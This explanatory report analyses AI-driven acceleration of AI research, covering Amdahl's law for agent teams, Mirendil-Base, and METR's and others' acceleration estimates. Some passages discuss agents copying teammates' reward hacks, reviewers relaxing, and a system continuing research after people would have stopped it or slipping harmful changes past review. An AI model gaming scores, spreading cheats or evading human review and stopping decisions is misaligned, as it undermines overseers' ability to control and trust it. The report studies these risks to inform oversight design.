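Suppose a research project would take one agent 1,000 hours, and 900 of those hours could be split among several agents, for instance by having them try out separate ideas. The other 100 hours of work must be done in order, because each decision depends on the result of the one before. With 100 agents, the 900 hours shrink to 9, so the whole project takes 109 hours, which is only about nine times as fast as with one agent.

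The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of agents. The result depends heavily on p:

| Agents | Speed-up if 90% can be divided | If 99% can be divided | If 99.9% can be divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
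| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 67 | 167 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Mirendil's aim is therefore easy to meet with two agents and very hard with hundreds. If 90% of the work can be divided among the agents, going from 100 agents to 200 makes the project only 4% faster. Making it 1.9 times as fast would require about 99.94% of the work to be divisible. In a 1,000-hour project, only about half an hour of work could then be sequential.

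Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. Similarly, researchers with more agents can test more ideas. But testing twice as many ideas at once doesn't always produce an answer much sooner. Suppose one idea in 20 works and each takes a day to test. One agent will take an average of 20 days to find a good one, and 20 agents will take about 1.6 days. With 40 agents the average falls only to about 1.1 days, because every test still takes a day.

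The same arithmetic applies to self-acceleration, which has to happen on fixed hardware. Suppose a system finds a way to run each agent on half the computing power. It could then run 200 agents instead of 100, which would cut the 109-hour project to 104.5 hours. If it could instead make the same 100 agents work twice as fast, the project would take 54.5 hours, because the work that has to happen in order would speed up too. The simple model of feedback treats both as a doubling of research effort, so it overestimates the acceleration of a system whose discoveries mostly let it run more agents.

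### How one researcher built Mirendil-Base

Mirendil's first model, Mirendil-Base, is the company's main public example of what agents can do under one person's direction. It is a coding model for the kind of work AI researchers do, and it has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026). Mirendil's funding announcement (2026) says that one researcher working with agents trained it from scratch in 3.5 months, using less than $10 million of computing. Neyshabur said in Lichtenberg's report that this usually takes hundreds of people at a leading company.

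Mirendil set strict rules to test whether one person working with agents could train a large model. DoNews' *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, reports that the researcher and the agents could not use an existing training framework or inherit any code. They could use general libraries such as PyTorch, and they took some popular open-source projects as examples. They had to build the training infrastructure, model design, training algorithms and data pipeline themselves. All the data was public. Mirendil says it bought none, used no synthetic data and did not train the model on another model's outputs.

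The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. The share of code they wrote is a poor guide to who determined the outcome, because a researcher can redirect weeks of work with one sentence, and a bad choice of model design would have wasted most of the budget however well the agents implemented it.

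The agents can't have run on Mirendil-Base at first, because it didn't exist yet. DoNews reports that Mirendil expects its own models to help build the next one, which suggests that other companies' models did most of the work on Mirendil-Base. Neither DoNews nor Mirendil's funding announcement names those models. Anyone trying to measure self-acceleration would need to know which they were, since a better model from another company is an outside resource.

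To test the result, Mirendil measured how well the model predicts code. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports the average scores on seven outside code repositories that appeared after training:

| Model | Prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better) | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | Further trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | Base |
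| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Further trained |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | Base |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | Base |

A base model has only learned to predict text, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were also trained to be more useful. DoNews points out that this further training usually makes a model slightly worse at prediction, so Kimi K3's real lead is probably larger than it looks. For the same reason, Mirendil-Base's lead over GLM-5.3 is probably smaller. The fairest comparisons are with the other two base models, and Mirendil-Base's error is 9% and 10% lower than theirs.

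This is a good result for one researcher, but Mirendil ran the test itself, and the test is narrow. Predicting the next piece of code is different from fixing a bug or designing an experiment. A model could be very good at predicting code and still be little help in building its successor.

The $10 million covers the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final training run, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. That list doesn't include salaries, the cost of building the software that runs the agents, or the later training that made the model more useful. The researcher also had colleagues at Mirendil, which has about 20 staff, all from leading AI companies, according to DoNews. DoNews doubts that an ordinary engineer could have directed the agents as well.

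Other companies have also trained strong base models cheaply. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a coding company's account of its own methods, says the company matched DeepSeek's base model for about $0.5 million and, for about $4 million, trained a model that predicted text better than every public base model. Magic seems to count only the training run, while Mirendil also counts the agents and experiments, so the two costs aren't directly comparable. Still, Mirendil's result is unusual because one person directed the whole project, not because its computing bill was low.

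Mirendil has since built a model and a platform that could help with its further research. It trained Mirendil-Base further to produce the model, Fern, which can take in up to 10 million tokens at once. That is enough for days of an agent's work, so Fern could search the complete logs for the cause of a failure, though it might still miss the relevant line. The platform, Lor, lets hundreds of agents write code and run experiments for days at a time.

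Mirendil says it "runs on Lor every day". If Fern does much of the work in Lor, the company is using one model to help build the next. But Lor also supports models from other developers, so we can't tell from its daily use how much Fern contributes.

### What the next model could show

A single project can't show acceleration, because that requires comparing how long at least two steps of the same size took. Neyshabur's comparison with hundreds of people is about uplift, meaning how much more productive a researcher is with AI than without it. That uplift figure is also only a rough guess, since no human team built the same model under the same rules.

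Mirendil's second model will probably take less work than its first, because the first project started without any code and the second can start with everything the agents wrote. This saving counts toward self-acceleration because it comes from the system's own work, but it happens only once. Comparing the third model with the second would be more informative, because both would start with working code.

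Larger versions of the first model won't show whether Mirendil's AI is improving itself either. EconoTimes reports that when Mirendil announced Mirendil-Base, it had already completed about 80% of the training for a version called Large and 19% for one called XL. According to DoNews, Large will have up to 2 trillion parameters and XL up to 10 trillion. Both should predict code better simply because they are larger and use more computing power. Mirendil had also only just begun further training of Mirendil-Base when it made the announcement, so its own finished models can't have designed Large.

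A better comparison would measure how long one researcher takes to reduce the prediction error by a fixed percentage, with the same computing budget and working hours each time. Mirendil would also have to separate its own progress from everyone else's. Suppose a researcher using Fern and the latest version of Lor makes the next gain in 2.5 months instead of 3.5, while another, using newer models from other companies but Mirendil's original software, makes the same gain in 2.7 months. The other companies' models would then account for most of the month saved. If the second researcher had instead used the original outside models and still needed 3.5 months, Mirendil's own improvements would probably explain the whole saving.

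Mirendil would get a clearer answer from many small models than from two large ones, because two researchers may differ in skill and luck affects any one project. It would then have to repeat the comparison with the next generation of its tools. Mirendil itself claims less than acceleration. In October it said that it had not reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement but was closer than before.

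### What agents need to coordinate

Amdahl's law doesn't account for the communication that real agents need. Summify lists communication, resource allocation and the agents' incentives among the problems Mirendil has to solve. *Do More Agents Help?* studied systems in which several agents work on a task through repeated turns. Each added agent helped less than the last, and beyond some number, coordination overhead made results worse. The best number of agents depended on the type of task, and every arrangement still needed a capable underlying model.

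Adding agents can slow the 1,000-hour project down if they have to read each other's findings. Suppose that, over the whole project, each agent spends six minutes reading the findings of each other agent. With 100 agents, this adds 9.9 hours, so the project takes 118.9 hours instead of 109. With 200 agents, the divisible work takes 4.5 hours less than with 100, but the reading takes ten hours more, so the project takes 124.4 hours. The project finishes fastest with about 95 agents.

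One remedy is to have a coordinator read everything and send out a short summary. With 200 agents, the coordinator has 20 hours of reading to do. Having a coordinator saves a lot of time if the other agents can keep working in the meantime, but if they need the summary to choose their next experiments, the reading becomes part of the work that has to happen in order.

Like a single agent's notes, the summary also has to include the conditions of each test. Otherwise, the whole team may avoid an idea that failed earlier but would now work.

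Work is easiest to divide among agents when the parts don't interfere. If 100 agents edit the same training script, each can make a change that works alone and breaks someone else's. Giving every agent its own copy only postpones these conflicts until someone has to combine the copies. Willison describes a project in which parallel agents spent close to a week writing a web browser from scratch. They produced more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files, but sceptics soon noticed that the automatic build was failing and that there were no instructions for building the browser. After the developers added instructions, Willison was able to run it. The agents had written code extremely quickly, but it was of little use until it worked as one program.

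Agents also risk repeating each other's experiments, more so than people do, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. Suppose 100 agents each choose at random from 200 equally promising experiments, without seeing the others' choices. They will run about 79 different experiments, and the other 21 runs will be duplicates. Doubling the team to 200 agents raises the number of different experiments only to about 127, an increase of about 60%. If 100 agents all choose from the same 20 obvious experiments, they will run at most 20 different ones.

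Agents can avoid most accidental duplication by claiming experiments on a shared list before starting them. The list has to allow deliberate repeats, though, because a promising result needs several runs with different seeds before anyone should trust it. If agents skipped every repeat, the system would accept lucky results faster.

Computing power is the hardest resource to share because agents and experiments compete for it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and each agent uses half of one. Fifty agents leave 75 chips for experiments, while 100 agents leave only 50, so doubling the team cuts the number of experiments it can run by a third. The larger team makes faster progress only if its experiments are, on average, more than 1.5 times as valuable. Better thinking could make them that valuable, but the benefit depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, and estimates of this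 vary enormously.

The system also needs a way to decide which experiments run first. If agents get chips in order of request, those with quick, obvious ideas will usually get them before an agent that is still preparing a difficult test. If each agent gets an equal share, none can run an experiment that needs half the chips. A central scheduler can reserve chips for such an experiment, but it needs good research judgement, and its bad choices affect every agent. Human laboratories have the same problem, but in an AI system one poor scheduler may misdirect hundreds of agents before a person looks at the results.

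### Responsibility and cheating in teams

Even a team that divides its work well may check it less carefully than a single agent would. In human groups, one cause is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member to leave a problem for someone else.

Adding reviewers can do harm if AI agents check less carefully when they know another agent is also checking. If one agent catches 90% of faults, two that work equally hard and make independent mistakes will catch 99%. But if each relaxes and catches only 60%, together they will catch 84%. The two agents would then cost twice as much as one careful agent and catch fewer faults.

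Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both remedies make clear who has to do what. A research team could do the same for ordinary scientific checks, making one agent responsible for looking for leaked test data and another for repeating the most important results. But the study concerned safety, so it doesn't establish that these roles would improve research.

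Sharing results can also spread cheating among agents. An agent that sees a teammate's reward hack earn a high score may copy it, just as it would copy a good idea.

Suppose 2% of agents cheat when they work alone and 40% cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it (these rates are invented). If 200 agents work separately, about four will cheat. If they share results and half see a successful cheat, about 42 will.

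If agents cause no problems when they work separately, that is only weak evidence that they will cause none as a connected team. So a system like Lor, in which hundreds of agents work together, needs its own test.

Teams of agents may have to compromise on how much they share. An open record of every attempt prevents duplicate work and spreads good ideas quickly, but it could just as quickly spread a method that scores well by cheating. A system could hold back each new method until an independent evaluator had checked it, but other agents would then have to wait to use it.

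### Why formal proofs divide well

Large teams of agents have better prospects in formal mathematics. EconoTimes reports that Resolution, an alignment research organisation, had agents write a computer-checked proof of a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka. The main stage took a week, produced about 600,000 lines of Lean code and cost an estimated $135,000 in tokens.

A long proof, such as this one or Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, consists of many smaller results, called lemmas, each with an exact statement. An agent needs only a lemma's statement to use it, and Lean lets the agent do so before anyone has proved the lemma, as long as the gap is marked. Agents can therefore work on the beginning, middle and end of a proof at once, although the finished argument runs in order. This greatly reduces the work that must be done in sequence, which, by Amdahl's law, limits the speedup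 from adding agents.

The exact statements also solve most of the coordination problems. A coordinator can give each lemma to one agent, which prevents duplication, and the agents share their findings by adding proved lemmas to a common library. Checking proofs takes computing power, but agents don't have to compete for long training runs with noisy results. If an agent's careless work leads to an error in a proof, Lean rejects it, so agents have much less need to check each other's work. In the browser project, by contrast, each file could look finished while the whole program failed to build.

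Lean can't catch a wrong definition, though, and a large team may build a lot on one before anyone notices. A team should therefore get the main definitions right before it divides the rest of the work.

To tell how close Resolution's agents came to Mirendil's aim, we would need to compare the week they took with the time half as many of the same agents would take. If the smaller team needed about 14 days, the scaling would be nearly proportional, but if it needed only eight days, most of the extra agents would have been wasted.

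The project gives some idea of what work is still hard to divide among agents. A researcher intervened about 30 times, or roughly four times a day, and the code needed substantial reorganising afterwards.

Resolution's agents also had the advantage of knowing that a proof existed and roughly which lemmas it needed, because mathematicians had already proved the theorem. Someone looking for a new training method doesn't know the steps in advance. Each experiment can change which one is worth running next, so a hundred agents can't start on the later experiments until somebody knows what they are.

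## Measuring acceleration inside AI companies

The largest feedback loops run inside the leading AI companies, whose models now help build their successors. AI's contribution to their progress is hard to isolate because none of these companies can rerun its last two years without AI for comparison, and all of them keep adding staff and computers. Outsiders have to judge the companies' pace from published figures, and the most widely discussed are often the least informative.

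### Five measures of acceleration

| Measure, from weakest to strongest | What a rise can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Staff trust AI with more of the work | Whether anything gets finished sooner |
| Output per researcher | People produce more code or run more experiments | Whether the extra output is useful |
| Time to finish a project | The whole process is faster, including waiting and review | Whether the projects were equally hard, and whether they made the models better |
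| Rate of capability gain | New models improve on old ones faster than before | Whether AI, staff or computers caused it |
| Rate of gain after allowing for computing power and staff | Something other than added resources raised the pace | Whether that something was AI, and whether the pace will keep rising |

The stronger measures are harder to obtain. A company can count lines of code automatically, but to adjust for added computing power and staff, it has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without them. Tests of what AI can do, such as Anthropic's comparison of Claude's research judgement with that of its researchers, aren't on the list because they measure ability rather than pace.

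### From lines of code to useful work

Anthropic has published detailed figures for the two weakest measures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to speed. A company could reach 80% without getting any faster if its engineers spent as long correcting Claude's code as they used to spend writing their own. When the share is already high, a small increase can also reflect a large change in the work. If it rises from 80% to 90%, AI goes from writing four lines for every human line to writing nine.

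The eightfold rise in code volume is more informative, although Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what it would imply for a researcher's total output. One of METR's models multiplies coding by other work, each raised to a power equal to its original share of the researcher's time. If coding used to take half the time, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, even if nothing else gets faster. All of METR's models gave an increase of more than a factor of two. But they assume a line of code is worth as much as before. If Claude uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in coding is fourfold and total output rises by a factor of 2 instead of 2.8.

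Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026. The 130 respondents estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and every technical employee could instead fit four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, into each hour. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely. There are also general reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing,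 and because people struggle to give calibrated answers.

Another problem is that working faster isn't the same as producing more value. In its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But if Anthropic would never have spent that much of an engineer's time on those errors, it gained the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved work.

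### More code without more products

Ordinary software companies can be used to check whether more code leads to more products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise.

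The constant share of reversals is good evidence that the extra changes weren't much worse than the old ones. It is weaker evidence that productivity doubled, because developers told to double their output have a reason to split one change into two. Twice as many changes also means twice as many reversals, each of which takes someone's time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. Downloads didn't rise to match, which suggests that the releases weren't much better. More likely, the extra code waited for people to review, test and combine it, or added features that few users wanted.

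The product that matters to an AI company is a better model. Eight times as much code could mean many more useful experiments, or many more tools for looking at the same ones.

### A fourfold uplift in one project

Suppose a team needs 100 days to develop a new training method without AI. With AI, its researchers write code and analyse results four times as fast:

| Part of the project | Days without AI | Days with AI |
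|---|---|---|
| Writing code and analysing results | 40 | 10 |
| Waiting for training runs | 40 | 40 |
| Reviewing work and deciding what to do next | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

In a survey about their hands-on work, the researchers can truthfully say that AI makes them four times as fast. But the whole project goes only 1.33 times as fast, because the training runs take as long as before and there is more code to review. Even if AI did the hands-on work instantly, the project would still take 65 days.

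A project's completion time can also understate the benefit. If the team uses the saved time to test more ideas, it may finish on day 75 with a much better method. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more of them with AI. A fair comparison of two projects therefore has to measure what each one achieved as well as how long it took.

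The gap between uplift and progress also appears across a whole company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. AI help with research speeds up only the algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making the labour four times as productive doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, because the square root of 4 is 2. If algorithms used to account for between half and two-thirds of all progress, the company's models then improve only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before. This assumes that the fourfold uplift covers everything researchers do, and the speedup is smaller if it covers only their coding.

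### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" within a year (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

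Most of OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day a researcher worked, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, which is roughly one agent running around the clock. But running time measures effort rather than progress, so an agent that spends 24 hours on a hopeless idea still adds three workdays to the total.

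Among OpenAI researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, which could explain much of the increase.

The success figures are a closer measure of useful work. Agents' success rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Changes in how researchers seek help may be the most telling evidence, though they are indirect. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments have broken. Waiting for a colleague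 to fix something can hold up a project for days, so removing that wait could matter more than faster coding.

OpenAI leaves out the details most useful for judging acceleration. It doesn't say what success rate on multi-day tasks would have counted as missing the goal, so outsiders can't check whether the system met it. The success rates also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have gone worse than the rest. OpenAI gives no single index of self-improvement and no estimate of how much faster its models are improving. It expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on agents because research has many other bottlenecks.

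### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the rate of capability gain comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could decline its requests for data.

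METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, because it knew when most of Anthropic's staff had gained access to each one. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The result depends on several choices:

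| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| Main estimate, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The second range matters more than the first because the 95% interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

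The speed-up also depends on the period used for comparison, March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly for part of that time. If its normal pace was 20% higher than the rate over that period, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

METR's overall judgement also drew on other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because these tasks are the easiest to train on and score.

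METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, that share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR was much less inclined to credit AI with the first part of the rise, in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

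Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks an uplift of about 10 times is plausible. She reasons that if overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast, and she squares that to get a labour uplift of four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Her figure is close to the staff's 12, but her calculation is rough and starts from METR's estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate.

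### The evidence readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports that METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence is also inconclusive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

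*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows how much the choice of models can matter. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models to its public ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models also make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its earlier pace, a reading that the public models alone could support.

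Anthropic's statements also changed with the audience. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it also said it was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

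The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. Under the policy, progress has dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

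### Allowing for computers and staff

A company's AI could improve faster simply because the company bought more computers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. But companies also use computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so more computers could still be part of the explanation.

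Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second use accounts for much of the speed-up. When researchers can test ideas faster, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add chips in proportion to the uplift from AI. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

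In this model, quadrupling labour alone makes software progress 2.1 times as fast. Quadrupling both inputs makes it four times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of that growth, measured in doublings. If the same split applied to the 80% that METR credited to AI, AI's own share would fall to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

A company that wants to know what AI is worth should partly count those chips as AI's contribution, because AI made them worth buying. But they don't count toward self-acceleration, because they came from outside the system.

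A company could make this adjustment with its own figures. Suppose software progress has doubled in speed, and the company has 1.5 times the research computing and 1.3 times the staff that its old growth trends would have given it. In Greenblatt's model, the extra computing accounts for a factor of 1.20 and the extra staff for a factor of 1.16. Together they account for 1.39, which leaves a factor of 1.44 for AI and everything else. This estimate would still depend on the model's two exponents, which nobody has measured precisely, but it would be much better evidence than a count of code.

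### Does Google DeepMind's evidence conflict?

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

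AI was writing most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, but one company reported a steady pace, while METR found that the other's pace had roughly doubled. This is strong evidence that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of acceleration.

On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict the October finding. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), an account of the same interview, reports that he also credited it for the faster launches. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

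Part of the conflict is over the definition of recursive self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, and he did not claim that the loop runs by itself. Under the stricter definitions, this isn't recursive self-improvement.

AI can also contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. Suppose Google's index used to rise by ten points a year, but research has become harder and people alone would now add only seven. If AI adds the other three, it accounts for 30% of the year's progress, but the index still rises by ten. Kavukcuoglu's view that AI is important and the October report's finding that nothing had accelerated would then both be correct.

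Accounts of what caused the most recent gains differ. Google credited Argon's unusually high score to computing power and organisation, but six weeks later Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement a large part of the credit for a series of releases that began with Argon. Both could have contributed, but determining how much each did would take an estimate like METR's 80%. The later models are unlikely to reconcile the two accounts, since Google must have been developing them when it wrote the October report. The release schedule is also weak evidence of faster research, because the four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can launch several versions of one generation in quick succession without speeding up its research.

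### One speed-up or a rising pace

Even if AI doubled Anthropic's pace, the pace may not keep rising. Three companies could gain the following numbers of points on a capability index in successive six-month periods, with AI help beginning in the third:

| Pattern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average gain after AI ÷ average gain before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 |
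| Lasting faster pace | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Rising pace | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 2.1 |

Comparing the averages can hardly distinguish these companies, although their futures would be very different. Anthropic's newer internal models make a single jump less likely. But METR's estimate compares one earlier rate with one later rate, so it can't show whether the pace rose and then held steady or is still rising.

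Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method better suited to measuring acceleration. It fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolic curves, to past results and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry in three of four measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. An invention like that can speed up progress at every company without making the next invention come sooner.

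Just sustaining a faster pace of research requires more and more help from AI, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Suppose a laboratory must double its staff every year for its algorithms to double in efficiency each year, and it does so. AI then makes every researcher four times as productive, and this uplift stays constant. In the simple model of research returns, efficiency doubles 2.3 times in the first year, 1.4 times in the second and 1.2 times in the third. By the fourth year the speed-up has almost disappeared, even though the researchers could still truthfully report a fourfold uplift.

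To keep efficiency doubling twice a year, the same laboratory would need an uplift of 2 at the start, 4 after one year and 8 after two. An uplift that quadrupled every year could support about three doublings a year. So for the pace to keep rising, the uplift has to grow by a larger factor each year.

If AI has sustained Anthropic's doubled pace for a year, this reasoning suggests that the uplift has been growing. A one-time gain from a new tool could not explain that growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to. He is more cautious about whether progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks that doubling the speed without hitting a bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments would hold research back, but the shortage could still slow research later. Some algorithms may also emerge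 only in larger training runs, so a company with a fixed supply of chips might not find them.

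## Human direction and limits on speed

As AI takes over more of the research, people have to choose which decisions to keep. Five matter most in a self-accelerating system:

| Decision | How often it comes up | What can happen if the system makes it |
|---|---|---|
| What the goal is | Every few months or years | The research moves towards whatever is easiest to improve |
| What counts as better | Whenever the score stops tracking the goal | The score rises because the standard has fallen |
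| How much to spend | At each budget review | Extra chips mask a slowdown |
| Which changes to keep | With every change | Mistakes build up in the system that does the later work |
| When to stop | At any time | The research continues after people would have ended it |

People need no more time to set the goal when the system speeds up, but if it makes ten times as many changes, approving them takes ten times as long. People are therefore likely to hand over approval before goal-setting.

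The rules for the budget and for deciding when to stop also need to account for the system's speed. If a team meets every Monday to decide whether the research should continue, a system that makes 10 changes a day will make 70 between meetings, and one that makes 100 a day will make 700. The team would keep more control if the system had to pause after every 70 changes. A fixed computing budget also restricts the system less as it becomes more efficient, because the same chip-hours produce more research.

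### Ten reviews a day

Suppose a team can carefully review ten changes a day, 2% of changes are harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful changes they examine. If the system produces ten changes a day, the team can review them all and will miss a harmful one about once every 50 days.

Then the system starts producing 100 changes a day, two of them harmful on average:

| What the team does | Changes accepted a day | Harmful changes missed |
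|---|---|---|
| Holds the system to ten changes a day | About 10 | One every 50 days |
| Hires ten times as many reviewers | About 100 | One every 5 days |
| Reviews the ten that software rates as riskiest and accepts the rest | About 100 | One every 2 days |
| Skims all 100 and catches only 30% of the harmful ones | About 100 | 1.4 a day |
| Reviews ten at random and accepts the rest | About 100 | 1.8 a day |

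The third row assumes that the software's ten include 80% of the harmful changes. Even hiring enough reviewers doesn't restore the old level of safety, because there are now ten times as many harmful changes to miss. To restore it, the reviewers would have to catch 99% of them. Hiring also helps only temporarily. If output doubles every three months, it will outgrow a tenfold increase in staff in about ten months.

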